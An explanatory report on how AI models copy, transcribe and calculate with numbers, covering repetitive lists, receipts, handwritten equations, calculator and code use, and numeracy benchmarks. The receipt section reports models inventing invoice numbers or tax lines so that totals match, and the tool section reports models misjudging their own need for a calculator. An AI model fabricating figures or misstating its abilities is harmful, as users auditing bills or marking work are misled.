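Everyday copying is much easier. A list of 100 such decimals has 2,800 digits, while a supermarket receipt with 30 prices has about 100. Llama 3.3 70B lost roughly one number in 300, or one for every 8,500 digits. If every digit carried the same risk, it would make an error on about one typed-out receipt in 85, and GPT-OSS 120B would make errors on far fewer. These rough figures suggest that good models copy short typed lists very reliably.

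### Losing the place in repetitive data

Random decimals do help a language model in one way, because no two of them look alike. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could find the next item to copy. It could keep count of its position, fetching the 41st item after the 40th, or it could search the original for the last few tokens it wrote and copy whatever follows them.

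The second method can fail when a number appears more than once in the original. Suppose the list is 4.20, 3.75, 4.20, 9.60. After writing 4.20, the model finds two matching places, one followed by 3.75 and the other by 9.60. If it picks the wrong one, it either skips part of the list or goes back and copies part of it again.

Researchers asked leading models to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. The measurements came from imaginary physics experiments, many with regular oscillations, so the same values recurred. The models also had to copy long strings made of only two symbols. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of these inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. In a separate test, the researchers repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols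 at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

In an extreme case from *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's, although leading models copy random strings accurately.

Wen and colleagues found signs of both methods inside a small model they had trained to copy. They blame the way current models represent position. A model can easily look back a fixed number of tokens, but the distance between an item and its copy depends on the length of the list. They therefore gave every token a row and a column, as in a table, so that an item and its copy share a column. They trained two versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one with rows and columns and one standard, to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. On strings about four times as long, the version with rows and columns copied 92% correctly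 and the standard version copied none correctly.

The test material was deliberately repetitive, so these results don't give an error rate for bank statements. Amounts recur there too, but usually next to a date and a payee that make each line different. A long column of bare readings with many equal values, such as hourly temperatures, is probably riskier to copy.

### Copying from the model's own working

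A model that works through a problem before answering usually has to copy the final result from the end of its working. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested whether small models copy that number even when it contradicts the rest of the working. The three main models had 1 to 2 billion parameters. Liu took school-level word problems that a model had solved correctly, altered the working, and had the model write only the final answer.

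In one test, Liu took correct working and added a final sentence that gave a wrong number as the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma-2-2B, tested on fewer problems, copied it 12% to 19% of the time. When the wrong number stood alone, without a phrase such as "the answer is", the rate fell to 45% for Qwen and 26% for Llama.

In another test, Liu kept the intermediate steps correct but replaced the final result with a wrong one, and Qwen solved only 7.6% of the problems. When Liu cut the working off before the result, Qwen solved 39.9%, and Llama's accuracy rose from 8.4% to 18.3%. So both models could sometimes do the last step themselves, but rarely did when there was a number to copy.

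Liu also had the models write their own working. When the final answer was wrong, it matched the last number in the working 90% to 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because working normally ends with the answer, and a person who had made a mistake earlier would also copy the wrong result. The altered workings show more clearly that the smallest models' answers depend little on whether the number fits the steps before it.

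Larger models were more selective. Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so between 4.5% and 32% of the time, depending on how the wrong number was chosen. Aravindan and Kejriwal similarly found that false sums in the first steps misled mainly the smallest of their 13 models. The leading chatbots use much larger models, so they are probably less prone to this error, but Liu did not test them.

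### Receipts, tables and PDFs

The figures people want copied are often in a photograph or a PDF. Models that accept images turn small patches of the picture into tokens, so a number on a receipt reaches the model as pieces of an image. The model then has to recognise each digit and work out which row and column the number belongs to.

In some tests, extraction is already very accurate. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested systems that extract data from technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 checks in each of three runs, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B passed 19 on average. Qwen lost many of its points by running out of time or never submitting an answer, rather than by misreading figures.

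Spreadsheets seem to be harder. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test on financial spreadsheets, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning) got a little over 90% of simple lookups right. A lookup requires only finding a figure and repeating it, so an error rate of up to one in ten is high. The same models got just over 30% of complex calculations right, but those also required choosing the right cells and doing the arithmetic.

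Receipts are closer to what most people would photograph. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, collected 10,656 real receipts, tickets and hotel bills, and tested models on 2,000 of them. The models had to fill in 19 fields, such as the invoice number, date, total and a list of items with prices. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's entries that are right with the share of the right entries it found. A perfect score is 1.

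| Model | All fields | Printed text | List of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on these receipts | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

GPT-5's score of 0.49 may understate the share of prices it copied correctly, because an item counted only if its amount was within 0.05 of the true one and its description and other details also matched. The human labels were also only 98.7% accurate. But the small model improved so much after training on similar receipts that label errors and strict marking can't explain most of the larger models' errors.

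Qwen3-VL confused similar digits, such as 1 and 7, especially in invoice numbers. Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible invoice number when the receipt had none. Models can also omit numbers. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which compares 58 models, gives an example in which one model dropped a category and its 25% weight from a clean page but kept the categories around it.

Wang and colleagues found that models, particularly Gemini, occasionally altered a price or invented a tax line when the items on a receipt did not sum to the total. *LAVA* (2026), a paper on auditing financial documents, describes a similar case in which the system made up a deduction so that the sums matched the stated total. Unlike random decimals, a receipt contains a clue to a wrong digit, because the prices should add up, but a model may give that clue more weight than the figure on the page.

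Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. It is also hard to measure on real receipts, because a model that misreads a digit may produce a figure that fits by chance.

### When a model corrects what it reads

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, found a way to separate the two. They built handwritten equations with exactly one wrong digit, using pen strokes that people had recorded for handwriting-recognition competitions. One example is 37 × 9 = 533, where the correct product is 333. They asked each model to transcribe the image and counted how often it wrote the correct equation instead, which they call a repair.

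A careless reader would also produce some repairs, since a handwritten 5 can look like a 3. To estimate how many, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama showed each model the same equations with a triangle in place of the plus, minus or multiplication sign. The digits then had no arithmetical meaning, so any misreading had to come from their shapes. From these readings they worked out C(w, v), the probability that the model reads a written digit w as v. If the model misreads a false equation, the probability that ordinary misreading turns it into exactly the true one is

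q = Π C(wᵢ, tᵢ) / (1 − Π C(wᵢ, wᵢ))

where wᵢ are the written digits, tᵢ the digits of the true equation, and Π means multiplying over all the digits. The bottom of the fraction is the probability of misreading at least one digit.

Suppose a model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 in 0.2% of cases. For 37 × 9 = 533, the numerator of q is 0.99^5 × 0.002, or 0.0019, and the denominator is 1 − 0.99^6, or 0.0585. So q is about 3%, which means about three in every 100 misreadings of this equation should change 533 to 333 by chance. The expected number of repairs is the sum of q over all the relevant misreadings.

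The main test used 300 false equations from 105 writers, and each model read every image three times. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama decided in advance that a model would count as repairing equations only if the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected repairs lay entirely above 2. The table shows the three commercial models and two of the ten open ones.

| Model | Repairs in 900 readings | Expected from misreading | Ratio (95% interval) |
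|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7 to 15.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1 to 28.1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8 to 7.5) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72 | 3.7 | 19.5 (9.1 to 32.6) |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 (0.3 to 9.3) |

All ten open models except GLM-4.6V-Flash met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna also met it, although it was generally unreliable at this task. Only a third of its readings of true equations were equations of the right form, and most of the rest were unrelated notation. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers added after seeing the other results, only just met the criterion. The test was inconclusive for GPT-6.1 Sol, which made too few errors of the relevant kind to show whether it repairs equations.

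Poor handwriting is not the main explanation for the repairs. The ten open models made 431 repairs, and in 218 of these the model had read the changed digit correctly all three times when shown the digits without the arithmetic signs. Two of the researchers also transcribed 60 of the false equations without knowing which were false. They made a few mistakes but never wrote the true equation.

### The same digit in two equations

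Another test kept the handwritten digit the same and changed the sum around it. For example, the handwritten 5 at the end of 21 + 24 = 45 is correct, but the same 5 at the end of 21 + 22 = 45 should be a 3. A model that reads only the shape should misread the 5 as a 3 equally often in both images, because the 5 is identical pixel for pixel.

All ten open models wrote the other digit more often when it made the equation correct, by between 2 and 29 percentage points. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked only for the digit in that position, the difference shrank to between 0 and 4 points. They also asked for the digit and then the whole equation in one reply. In up to 14% of the replies to images with false equations, the model reported the digit as written and then put the correct one in the equation. The reverse happened in at most 1.4%. The models therefore seem to make most of these changes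 while writing out the equation, after reading the digit correctly.

Yet when the open models received the false equations as text and were told to copy them exactly, no model changed more than 0.7% of them into the true version, and five models never did. So false arithmetic alone is not enough to cause a repair. A handwritten digit is usually a little ambiguous, which may give the arithmetic more influence than it has over typed digits. Pasting text into a chatbot is therefore much safer than uploading a photograph.

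### Why repairs help some users and harm others

Claude Opus 5.5 transcribed 94.3% of the true equations exactly but only 83.4% of the false ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 94.1% and 86.1%. The models sometimes corrected a false equation instead of copying it, but this accounts for only about one percentage point of each gap. Much of the rest may arise because a model can use the arithmetic to settle a doubtful digit in a true equation, much as people recognise a letter more easily inside a word. Most sums on paper are correct, so this method usually gives the right digit.

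A teacher who asks a chatbot to mark homework needs to know what the pupil wrote. If the pupil wrote 533 and the model copies it as the correct answer, 333, it will mark a wrong answer as right, and the transcription will look consistent. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimate that if 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the open models would turn between 2 and 16 of them into correct ones. An auditor has the same problem with a receipt whose items do not add up to the total, because the audit may be meant to find that discrepancy.

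Those estimates come from clean images of single equations. The researchers also tested the models on 232 photographed handwritten solutions, each containing one deliberately wrong number. The ten open models replaced it with the correct number in 7% to 32% of readings. The researchers could not calculate how many of these replacements ordinary misreading would produce, because they had no readings of the same handwriting in correct solutions. Instead, they counted how often the models wrote a different wrong number that was just as far from the written one. The models wrote the correct number 1,040 times and this other number three times, so chance misreading can explain very little of the effect. In a test with images that imitated poor scans, only seven of the ten models met the criterion, mainly because the models corrected fewer wrong numbers.

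Telling the models to transcribe exactly what was written, even if the equation was wrong, reduced repairs in all ten models. Repair rates ranged from 0.9% to 8.0% without this instruction and from 0% to 6.2% with it. Gemma 4 12B stopped making repairs, but six models still met the criterion. Cutting the image up and showing the model one symbol at a time was more effective at removing the influence of the arithmetic, but it also reduced exact transcriptions of correct equations by 24 to 85 percentage points.

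## What step-by-step reasoning and calculation tools repair

Companies make chatbots' arithmetic more reliable in two main ways. The model can write out its working before it answers, or it can write a short program that does the calculation on an ordinary computer. However, both methods also give the model more figures to copy.

### Why written working helps

Suppose a model has to multiply 4,718 by 36. If it answers at once, it must begin with the leading digits of 169,848, which depend on carries it has not worked out. If it writes out its working, it can multiply 4,718 by 30 to get 141,540, then by 6 to get 28,308, and then add the two. Each result becomes part of the context, so the model can use it in later steps. It can also split 4,718 × 6 into 4,000 × 6, 700 × 6, 10 × 6 and 8 × 6, which require little more than the multiplication table. It can also work from the units leftward, as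 people do on paper, before writing the final number in the usual order.

Ni describes written working as an external memory that holds carries, aligned columns and partial results. It doesn't change how the tokenizer split the original numbers, and each step it adds has its own small risk of error.

Even a little step-by-step reasoning may make a large difference. In the forum test of 5.9 = x + 5.11, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did far better than the chat model with none. These were different versions, though, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

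### Gemini 3 with minimal and high reasoning

Ni made a cleaner comparison by running one model, Gemini 3, at two reasoning settings on Number Cookbook, a collection of basic tasks such as adding, comparing numbers, converting fractions to decimals and picking out digits.

| | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary lengths | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Correct, longer numbers | 63.4% | 85.0% |
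| Reasoning tokens per question | 0 | 6,084 |
| Tokens in the reply | 169 | 38 |
| All tokens, including the question | 293 | 6,247 |

On longer numbers, high reasoning cut the error rate from 36.6% to 15.0%. The error rate fell by 28.7 percentage points on arithmetic and tasks that work through digits, but only 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing and converting numbers. We would expect this difference if step-by-step reasoning mainly helps with carries and partial results. With high reasoning, the model used about 21 times as many tokens.

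On numbers of ordinary length, the error rate rose from 7.5% to 13.6%. Ni attributes this to "overthinking", in which a model abandons a right answer or makes a new mistake on an easy problem. This is possible, but Ni does not break down the wrong answers, some of which may have been right answers in the wrong format.

The marking required an exact match, but Number Cookbook includes fractions and scientific notation, in which one value can have several correct forms. In Atta-Duncan's experiment, this kind of marking rejected hundreds of right answers. The replies at the two settings also differed greatly in length, so the marking program may have handled them differently. Marking may also have affected Gemini's score on a set of school-level word problems. At the minimal setting, Gemini got only 26.4% right, against 96.8% for GPT-5.4, which is hard to explain by bad arithmetic alone. Ni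 reports how many individual digits were right for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Gemini. Gemini's figures might have shown whether its wrong answers were near misses.

The 169-token length also suggests that replies in the minimal setting often showed some working, since a bare answer to a short problem needs far fewer tokens. The comparison is therefore probably between a little working and a lot. The improvement on long numbers is likely to be real, because it is large and fits the theory. The drop on ordinary numbers is only weak evidence that more reasoning makes a chatbot worse at household sums.

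Extended reasoning uses more computing time and makes users wait, so companies offer it selectively. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the "Instant" level is meant for everyday questions. Paying users can choose higher levels, and free users can select "Think" for harder questions. Someone adding up a bill is unlikely to do either, so everyday sums probably get less reasoning than the difficult problems in many tests.

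### How a chatbot calculates with a program

With code execution, the model no longer has to do the arithmetic. Ni traces the method to Gao and colleagues' work on program-aided language models, which first circulated in 2022 and appeared at a conference in 2023. Their models wrote the solution to a word problem as a program, and an ordinary Python interpreter calculated the answer. Also in 2023, Schick and colleagues trained a model to decide when to call a calculator or another tool, and chatbots now combine the two ideas.

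Suppose a driver in Britain asks how many litres of petrol a 300-mile trip will take in a car that does 40 miles per gallon. The trip takes 7.5 gallons, and a British gallon is 4.54609 litres, so the answer is 34.1 litres.

| Step | What does it | Exact or predicted | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start a program | Model | Predicted | Guesses "about 30 litres" without one |
| 2. Write the program, with the user's numbers | Model | Predicted | Types 200 miles instead of 300 |
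| 3. Run it | Ordinary computer | Exact, apart from rounding | Almost none |
| 4. Put the result into the context | Product | Exact | Almost none |
| 5. Write the reply | Model | Predicted | Writes 31.4 instead of 34.1 |

The model starts a program by writing certain tokens, so whether it does so is also a prediction. A developer who uses Gemini can switch code execution on, but Google's *Code execution* notes that the model then controls when it runs. Ni points out that code execution moves the problem of reading numbers correctly but doesn't remove it. It helps most when the numbers are already in a file, because a program can read a spreadsheet directly and the model does not have to copy each figure. According to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide, ChatGPT reads the first several rows to identify what the columns contain, then writes code that works on the data. For a column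 of 5,000 payments, the model may need to copy only the total into its reply. With a photograph or scan, the model has to read the figures itself. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that the chatbot may not reliably extract exact values from images of tables, and recommends a spreadsheet or text file when exact values matter.

### The same long sums with code

Bie and colleagues tested the effect of code execution directly by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the 10,000 sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits, both with and without it. The version with code usually wrote a short Python program, and it was the only one of the seven systems whose accuracy did not fall substantially as the numbers grew longer. Python can add whole numbers of any length exactly.

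The remaining errors came from the first and last steps in the table, when the model did not use the tool or copied the program's answer wrongly. Bie and colleagues show accuracy only as a curve and do not give a figure for how many errors remained.

Everyday questions differ from this test in ways that partly offset each other. A total on a bill is much easier to copy than a 100-digit sum. But the prompts in the experiment stated the calculation outright, while a question about fuel, rent or a recipe leaves more room for mistakes in working out what to calculate.

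### Which chatbots calculate with code

Most well-known chatbots can run programs, and several offer this for free. The table is based on OpenAI's guides and its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, Mistral's *Analyze data*, a Microsoft support page, and Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*.

| Chatbot | Calculating with code | Free version |
|---|---|---|
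| ChatGPT | Runs Python for some data-analysis tasks | Includes data analysis, with a separate usage limit |
| Claude | Writes and runs code, such as Python | Included and on by default; counts towards the usual limits |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Runs Python on uploaded data | Included, with daily limits |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Runs Python for calculations | Apparently not; a note mentions a business subscription |
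| Gemini | Analyses uploaded spreadsheets; Google does not explain when the app runs code | Includes uploads for signed-in users, with lower limits |

OpenAI's page on free accounts is from early December 2026. The Claude page is from May, and the Microsoft page is from 2025, so its terms may have changed.

None of these pages says that the chatbot will use a program for a sum typed into an ordinary conversation. They mostly describe files, charts and longer analyses. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* advises users to double-check responses but does not say when the app calculates with code. Whether a chatbot uses code can change the answer, as it did when the United Nations University tried GPT-5 in two modes of Microsoft 365.

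Free and paying users may also get different results. Free ChatGPT accounts use GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI calls the fastest and cheapest model in its family, while most paid plans offer GPT-6 or GPT-6.2. Free users can send unlimited everyday messages but have a separate limit on data analysis. After reaching it, they can still ask for a calculation, but the model would presumably have to answer without running a program, though OpenAI does not explain what happens then.

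A user can sometimes see whether a program ran. When ChatGPT has used Python, its reply may include a "View Analysis" option that shows the code, according to the University of Maine System.

### When models skip a tool they need

A chatbot that has a calculator may still answer without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how often this happens with six open models and GPT-5.5. Each model answered the same problems without a calculator, when told to use one, and when free to choose. For arithmetic, they counted a calculator call as useful if the model answered correctly when told to use the calculator and incorrectly without it.

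GSM-Hard is a set of 1,319 school-level word problems in which large numbers replace the original small ones. The table shows what five of the open models did when they could choose.

| Model | Used the calculator | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94% | 56% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 2% |

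GPT-OSS, Mistral and GPT-5.5 skipped many calculator calls that would have corrected their answers. Yet the models that used the calculator most were not the most accurate. When Llama had to use it, 10 wrong answers became right and 219 right answers became wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to use the calculator or its output properly. When a separate program decided when Mistral should use the calculator, Mistral called it on 43% of the problems and its accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. So calling the calculator helps only if the model can set up the calculation and use the result.

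Another test asked the models to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits, which the open models could almost never do unaided. Most of them called the calculator nearly every time and got almost everything right. Llama called it for all 1,000 problems but solved none. The calculator would have corrected 656 of Mistral's answers, but Mistral didn't call it in 305 of those cases. Both Mistral figures should be treated with some caution, because another passage in the paper says the calculator corrected only one answer.

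Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing any on GSM-Hard, and it sometimes used the calculator after reporting no need. A chatbot's claim that it can do a calculation without a tool is therefore poor evidence that it can. For most of the open models, a small program that read the model's internal values predicted the need for help better than the model's own reply did. As in the tests on comparing numbers, the models contained useful information that was missing from their answers.

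The experiment limited replies to 512 tokens, whereas Gemini used about 6,000 tokens of reasoning in Ni's test. With a higher limit, the models might need the calculator less often. Consumer products also have their own instructions about tools, so these rates do not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

Models differ widely in how often they run code, even on problems that invite it. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of one such set of mathematics problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Models without extended reasoning ran code much less often.

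Skipping the calculation tool may affect ordinary users most on short sums. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) warns that a model may do a small multiplication itself instead of calling the tool, and get it wrong. The paper does not measure this, but it is plausible, because a restaurant bill looks easy enough to answer directly, while a 60-digit sum obviously needs a program.

Some models call a tool and then disregard its output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers from four models on four sets of difficult problems. For every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of the errors occurred when the tool's output was right but the model gave its own, conflicting answer. This goes beyond the copying errors that Bie and colleagues saw, because the model replaces the correct result with its own.

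Models also commonly make the opposite mistake of using a tool for no reason. When *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) offered leading models only tools unrelated to the question, they called one about 20% of the time. For arithmetic, an unnecessary call usually only adds time, but Llama's 219 spoiled answers show that it can do harm.

### A correct calculation with the wrong gallon

Even when a model uses a program and copies the result faithfully, the program may calculate the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gave models a calculator and two ways of running code, then examined the failures by hand. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters failed mostly by writing incomplete expressions, such as "45 \* 67 \* 89 \*", or choosing the wrong tool. On hard tasks, the leading models failed mainly by writing code that looked right but had faulty logic. In one example,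 a program sorted a list from largest to smallest when the task was to sort it from smallest to largest.

Wrong logic in a program is harder to notice than an incomplete expression, because the program still runs and returns a plausible result. An incomplete expression normally produces an error message, which gives the model a chance to try again.

The question about petrol shows how this can happen. Suppose the model writes this program for the British driver:

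```
miles = 300
miles_per_gallon = 40
litres_per_gallon = 3.785411784
print(miles / miles_per_gallon * litres_per_gallon)
```

The computer divides 300 by 40, multiplies by the factor and gets 28.39 litres, which the model copies correctly into its reply. Both numbers from the question are right, and so is the arithmetic, but the factor, 3.785411784, is the number of litres in a US gallon. The trip needs 34.1 litres, so the answer is 17% too low. A driver who put 28.39 litres in an empty tank would run out about 50 miles early.

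The same kind of mistake led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. A chatbot could also make it without a program, and so could a person with a calculator. Many unit converters, however, list US and imperial gallons separately, so the user has to choose between them. In the chatbot's program, the model makes the choice, and the name "litres_per_gallon" doesn't show that there was one. OpenAI advises users to review the code and its assumptions, but only someone who knows, or looks up, which gallon holds 3.785 litres can notice this error.

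## What benchmarks of numerical skill show

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In most of them, a wrong conversion factor, a miscopied figure and an arithmetic slip all count simply as a wrong final answer. One of the most widely used is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six.

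Leading models now solve more than 95% of these problems, according to Ni, but this is little evidence of how well they perform single operations. For the first published results, Cobbe and colleagues trained the models to mark their calculations and had a calculator fill in the results, because they had found that miscalculation was a common source of errors.

The numbers in these tests are also easy. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The only calculations are 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. Many test writers choose numbers that give whole-number answers, but real prices and measurements rarely do.

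A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because it can come from bad arithmetic or from choosing the wrong steps. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) checked the equations that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote in its working on GSM8K and found that 98.9% were correct. If a problem needs four calculations and errors are independent, arithmetic errors would affect about 4% of problems. The model got about 15% wrong, so most of its mistakes probably came from choosing the wrong steps.

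### One operation at a time

Number Cookbook tests each operation separately, without word problems. It has 17 tasks and four number formats: whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Not every task makes sense in every format, which leaves 41 combinations.

| Kind of task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3/8 + 2/5 | 31/40 |
| Comparison | The larger of 44.418 and 65.669 | 65.669 |
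| Digits | How often 2 occurs in 27422 | 3 |
| Conversion | 50194 to three significant figures | 5.02e4 |

Yang and colleagues tested models on numbers of up to 20 digits in the harder tasks and up to 100 in the easier ones, and told them to give only the result, without tools or written working. In 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy at adding whole numbers fell from nearly 100% in the shortest of four length bands to about 15% in the longest. With fractions and scientific notation, even the best models averaged below 20% accuracy on numbers of up to four digits.

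The main score counts only exact answers. A second score is the share of digits that match when the model's answer and the right answer are lined up at the decimal point. In an example from the paper, the right answer is 31415.92653582 and the model gives 425.925535321. Eight of the 13 digits match, so the answer scores 62%, although it is too small by a factor of about 74. But if the right answer is 1,000 and the model gives 999, no digits match, although the error is only 0.1%. Matching digits therefore show that a model got part of the procedure right, but not that its answer was close.

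### Numbers in lists and tables

People often want a chatbot to find a figure before calculating with it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, built NumericBench to test both skills. It has 12,000 calculations with decimals, along with questions about lists of numbers, share prices and weather records. For example, a model may have to find the date on which a share first closed at 61.76 yuan in a table of about 27,000 tokens.

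Most questions about lists and tables have eight options, so guessing would get 12.5% of them right. In early 2025, GPT-4o got 41.7% of lookups in number lists right and 37.5% of those in share tables. Three students who took the same kinds of test got every question right.

Some scores were below chance. GLM-4-Long, a Chinese model, got 8.4% on weather lookups. Guessing on 1,000 questions would almost never produce a score that low, so some replies probably contained no readable choice. Li and colleagues note that several models broke down on long inputs, so a low score here may mean that a model could not handle the table's length, rather than that it misread numbers.

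### The same problem with new numbers

GSM-Symbolic tests whether a model can still solve a familiar problem when its details change. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers, making 50 versions of each.

They also made problems harder by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In a harder version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. Adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings the cost to $18. Each added clause requires more steps, but the arithmetic stays easy. Gemma 2 9B scored 79.1% on the basic problems, 68.1% with one added clause and 41.8% with two.

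Accuracy fell most when problems included clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini scored 18.0% on such problems, compared with 83.7% on GSM8K. The best model in the test, o1-preview, scored 77.4% on them.

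Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning logically. Ivanova and colleagues disputed the statistics behind several of the comparisons. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that, on their critics' assumptions, the differences in scores between the original problems and the versions with new values are not significant. But chance cannot explain a fall from 83.7% to 18.0%.

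Arithmetic errors explain little of these drops. Between 97% and 99% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's working were correct, whether or not the problems had extra clauses. GSM-Symbolic therefore mainly tests whether a model can choose the right calculation.

### Why the ranking changes between tests

In 2026 Ni ran Number Cookbook, NumericBench and GSM-Symbolic on the same models. The table shows the percentage scores of two of them.

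| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number Cookbook, ordinary lengths: exact answers | 76.6 | 82.2 |
| Number Cookbook, ordinary lengths: correct digits | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Number Cookbook, longer numbers: exact answers | 40.2 | 50.0 |
| Number Cookbook, longer numbers: correct digits | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2 | 71.0 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic in context | 84.8 | 73.2 |
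| NumericBench, list of 100 numbers | 98.3 | 33.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic, new values | 96.8 | 75.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic, one added clause | 94.3 | 85.5 |

Claude gave more exact answers on Number Cookbook, but GPT-5.4 led on the other two benchmarks. Ni attributes this to GPT-5.4 being better at understanding questions in ordinary language and following instructions, skills that matter less for bare operations.

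That could explain some of the gap on GSM-Symbolic, but it fits NumericBench's arithmetic less well, because those questions are almost as bare as Number Cookbook's. In the original benchmark, one version uses "a+b" and the "context" version uses "a plus b". GPT-5.4 led by about 13 percentage points on the first and 12 on the second, so the wording made hardly any difference.

The mix of tasks probably matters more. Number Cookbook's average includes fractions, scientific notation and counting digits, while NumericBench's arithmetic uses only decimals. A model can therefore be ahead on one average and behind on the other even if it adds equally well in both. Ni found, for example, that Claude could reliably compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 could, while Gemini was best at counting digits.

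The ranking also depends on how answers are scored. When scored by correct digits, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on Number Cookbook as well. It made more mistakes than Claude, but they were more often partly right. With every question weighted equally, GPT-5.4's wrong answers on numbers of ordinary length had about 55% of their digits right, compared with about 34% for Claude's. Some of Claude's wrong answers may have been replies in an unexpected format, which could score close to zero even if the value was correct.

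Claude's 33.9% on the list of 100 numbers also looks too low. With extended reasoning, the same model got over 90% of simple lookups right in the test on financial spreadsheets. The list questions include comparisons and averages as well as lookups, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the difference.

### Scores that are hard to believe

Several of the 2026 scores on GSM-Symbolic are lower than those of much weaker models in 2024.

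| Model | Year of test | New values | One added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 79.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 75.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 2026 | 78.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 2026 | 26.4 | 10.5 |

The best models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy when a problem had one more clause, and GPT-5.4 lost only 2.5 percentage points. The large drops occurred with smaller models or irrelevant clauses. Ni gives no results for irrelevant clauses, so these scores don't show whether newer models still make errors such as subtracting the small kiwis from a total when size is irrelevant.

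With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 scored a third as much as Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller and older model from the same company. Gemini 3 may have had to answer without any working. Ni describes some of the 2026 tests as "direct-answer", whereas in 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues showed every model eight worked examples and told it to solve the problem step by step. Leaving out the working can lower scores a lot. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

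But Gemini also scored below Gemma with high reasoning, when it had plenty of room for working. A limit on reply length could have cut some replies off, as happened in Atta-Duncan's experiment. That would lower scores most on the longer problems, which fits Gemini's results but not Claude's, since Claude did almost ten points better with the added clause, even though the clause makes the problems harder. An unlucky choice of numbers is not a good explanation either, because the leading models' scores in 2024 typically varied by only two or three points between sets of 100 problems.

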